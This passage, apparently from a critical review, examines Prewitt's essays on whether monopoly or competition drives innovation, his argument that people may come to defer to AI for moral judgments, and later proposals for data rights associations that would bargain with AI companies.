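In his third Noema essay, *The Progress Paradox*, Prewitt disputes that competition drives innovation, a surprising position for a former antitrust lawyer. The essay opens with a March 2024 speech by Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, who said that hungry startups produce the breakthroughs that lumbering monopolies can't. She credited antitrust cases against IBM and AT&T with clearing the way for personal computing and the internet. Prewitt does agree with her that governments shouldn't protect national champions.

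Prewitt takes his theory from two mid-century economists. John Kenneth Galbraith taught that competition leaves firms too little profit to pay for research. Kenneth Arrow explained that competitive markets give firms little reason to invest in knowledge, because rivals copy it. Suppose a firm spends $10 million on a process that saves $1 on each of the 20 million units its industry sells a year. If every rival copies the process at once, the price falls by $1, customers save $20 million a year and the inventor never recovers its costs. Research therefore needs either limits on copying or another source of money. Governments can grant patents or fund research directly, and a monopolist can fund it from its profits.

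Prewitt's main historical evidence is the telephone. When Alexander Graham Bell's early patents expired in 1894, new companies rushed in and prices fell, but nobody invested in long-distance lines that rivals could use. From 1907, AT&T bought up many small operators and improved the long-distance network, while charging exorbitant prices. In 1913 the government in effect accepted its monopoly in return for letting smaller companies pay to use its lines. AT&T finished the first coast-to-coast line a year later and founded Bell Labs in 1925.

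He sees the same pattern in Silicon Valley, where investors value startups at many times what their profits justify because they expect them to become monopolies or sell themselves to one. The investor Peter Thiel has said that "capitalism and competition are opposites". In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the chance to charge monopoly prices, at least for a while, encourages firms to take risks.

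Prewitt blames both sides of the American political center for missing this. The center-left assumed that private innovation served the public, and the center-right assumed that free markets produced it.

Arrow's work only partly supports Prewitt's argument, though. His 1962 paper explained the copying problem, but it also showed that a monopolist can have *less* reason to invent than a firm in a competitive industry, provided the inventor can keep others from copying. Suppose a new process saves $2 a unit in an industry that sells 10 million units. An inventor who controls the process can collect nearly $20 million a year. A monopolist that already keeps prices high might sell only 5 million units, so the saving is worth little more than $10 million to it. An inventor needs control over the idea, which is different from control over the market. Prewitt lists patents and market dominance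 as two ways of limiting competition, but his argument often shifts between them.

The history of Bell Labs also supports Khan's side. In 1956 AT&T, whose monopoly paid for the lab's research, settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its existing patents, most of them for free. Martin Watzinger and colleagues found in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020) that this produced a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telephone equipment, where AT&T could still shut out competitors. The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey similarly argues in Chicago Booth's *Why Human Progress Is Not Inevitable* that progress can reverse when entrenched institutions block new ideas.

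Prewitt is right that competition alone won't pay for basic research, and few economists would disagree. That doesn't mean a country needs dominant companies to fund it, and Prewitt himself doesn't want to rely on them. He says a society can leave technology to private investors and accept the social damage, put its citizens' welfare first and risk falling behind, or have the state direct its development. He leans towards the last option, with more public ownership of infrastructure, but admits that officials would need strict ethics rules to keep private interests out.

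He also wants shorter patents and a copyright law that stops AI companies from training on creative work without permission. He wants to change antitrust law because it lets a large company demand discounts from suppliers but forbids small businesses to join together and do the same. Antitrust law may also affect his data plan, since a coalition that sets a price for its members' data could look like a cartel. American labor unions needed an exemption from antitrust law for a similar reason.

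### Leaving moral judgment to machines

Prewitt's main essay on AI, *Will AI Improve Exponentially At Value Judgments?* (2024), is about what happens when people start asking AI what is right. Prewitt argues that nobody can measure how good a machine is at moral or artistic judgment. Asking the public doesn't work because the public may be wrong, and asking wise people requires first deciding who is wise. Scoring a picture for features people associate with beauty assumes that beauty consists of those features.

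Developers *can* measure how well an AI predicts people's answers, and Prewitt thinks the danger comes from this. As the predictions improve, busy people will start to accept the AI's answers instead of working out their own, which will make the predictions look even better. Suppose an AI's answers to a set of dilemmas match what 70% of people think. If half of the remaining 30% consult it and adopt its view, its score rises to 85%, though the AI hasn't changed. He therefore expects the score to jump suddenly if many people defer to the AI and to plateau if they don't.

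Chess players also learn from machines, but winning shows that a chess engine plays well, and no comparable result shows that a machine's moral judgment is good. Prewitt is happy for people to use AI to explore a hard decision, such as whom to marry, but he wants them to make the moral part of the judgment themselves. He hopes that leaving that part to AI will come to seem "uncool".

The feedback loop is a real risk, but it is easier to detect than Prewitt allows. Researchers could compare people who use an AI for moral advice with similar people who don't. If the AI's score rose only among its users, researchers would know that those users had moved towards its views, without having to settle any moral question. The comparison wouldn't show whether the users' judgment had got better or worse, and on that point his argument holds.

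But it also applies to human advisers. Nobody can prove that a priest or a wise aunt has better moral judgment, and people still learn from them. Prewitt thinks it is right for humans to influence one another's values because they have to stand behind those values as members of a society. That is a reason to hold people responsible for what they decide, but it doesn't show that a machine's advice is worse.

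Prewitt discussed the essay with Joe Edelman, co-founder of the Meaning Alignment Institute, on a December 2024 podcast episode. Edelman's group had built a chatbot that asks people what matters to them in a decision and tries not to suggest an answer. It then shows them other people's values and asks which are wiser. According to Edelman, over 90% of participants found a value they thought wiser than their own. He also thought that good moral reasoning has recognizable steps, as when a parent who cared only about her children's happiness today begins to consider their future too. He thought governments could test whether AI models make people defer.

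Prewitt told Edelman that his worry mostly didn't apply to the chatbot because it resists giving answers. But he feared that once people were used to discussing intimate questions with AI, a more prescriptive answer would always be "a click away". He also called himself "some kind of a moral realist", meaning he thinks moral questions have true answers whatever people believe, and pressed Edelman on whether people should obey a machine that learned those answers. Edelman said no, because comforting a distraught friend takes skill and attention that people can't hand over to a computer. Prewitt wasn't fully convinced, but he warned listeners that he was partly playing devil's advocate, so his questions in RadicalxChange's transcript are a poor guide to his own position.

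The same caution applies to RadicalxChange's *Audrey Tang*, an interview recorded on 9 March 2025, in which Prewitt mostly asked questions. He brought up the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who thought radio had favored authoritarian politics, and asked what kind of government AI would favor. Prewitt himself worried that reformers were trying to rebuild a democracy suited to the age of television. Tang answered that AI's effect on government depends on how people use it, and preferred systems that translate and summarize in the background of a group conversation to chatbots that talk to one person at a time. Prewitt moved on without saying whether he agreed.

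### Bargaining with AI companies

In August 2026 Prewitt returned to data coalitions with new allies. *Toward Associational Data Rights* (Cochrane, Prewitt and colleagues, 2026) renames them "Data Rights Associations" and proposes that they bargain with technology companies for households, churches, small businesses and other groups. The brief came out of a working group that Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies convened with Prewitt, Lacey Strahm of the software nonprofit OpenMined and Salomé Viljoen, a law professor at Michigan. It presents the plan as a defense of family life against addictive products and AI companions, a very different setting from the cryptocurrency conferences where RadicalxChange found its early followers.

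The same argument about shared data now extends to AI. Cochrane and colleagues write that a chatbot's answer draws on the person who asked and on everyone whose work trained the model, so they all helped produce it and should have a say in how companies use it. Companies would be legally required to bargain in good faith, and a neutral arbitrator would step in if talks failed. This improves on the strike over Slack because a small association could get a decision without asking its members to give up the service.

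Arbitration doesn't settle what happens when associations disagree about the same data. A family photograph might show members of five associations, one of which forbids its use in training AI. If companies had to follow the strictest rule, every association would have a veto. If they could follow the loosest, they would deal with whichever association asked for least, and the race to the bottom that Prewitt wanted to stop would start again among the associations. Henderson and Prewitt acknowledged in 2023 that coalitions would need a higher authority to settle such conflicts. That authority, whether a regulator or a network of escrow agents, would make many of the decisions that Prewitt wanted members to make for themselves.
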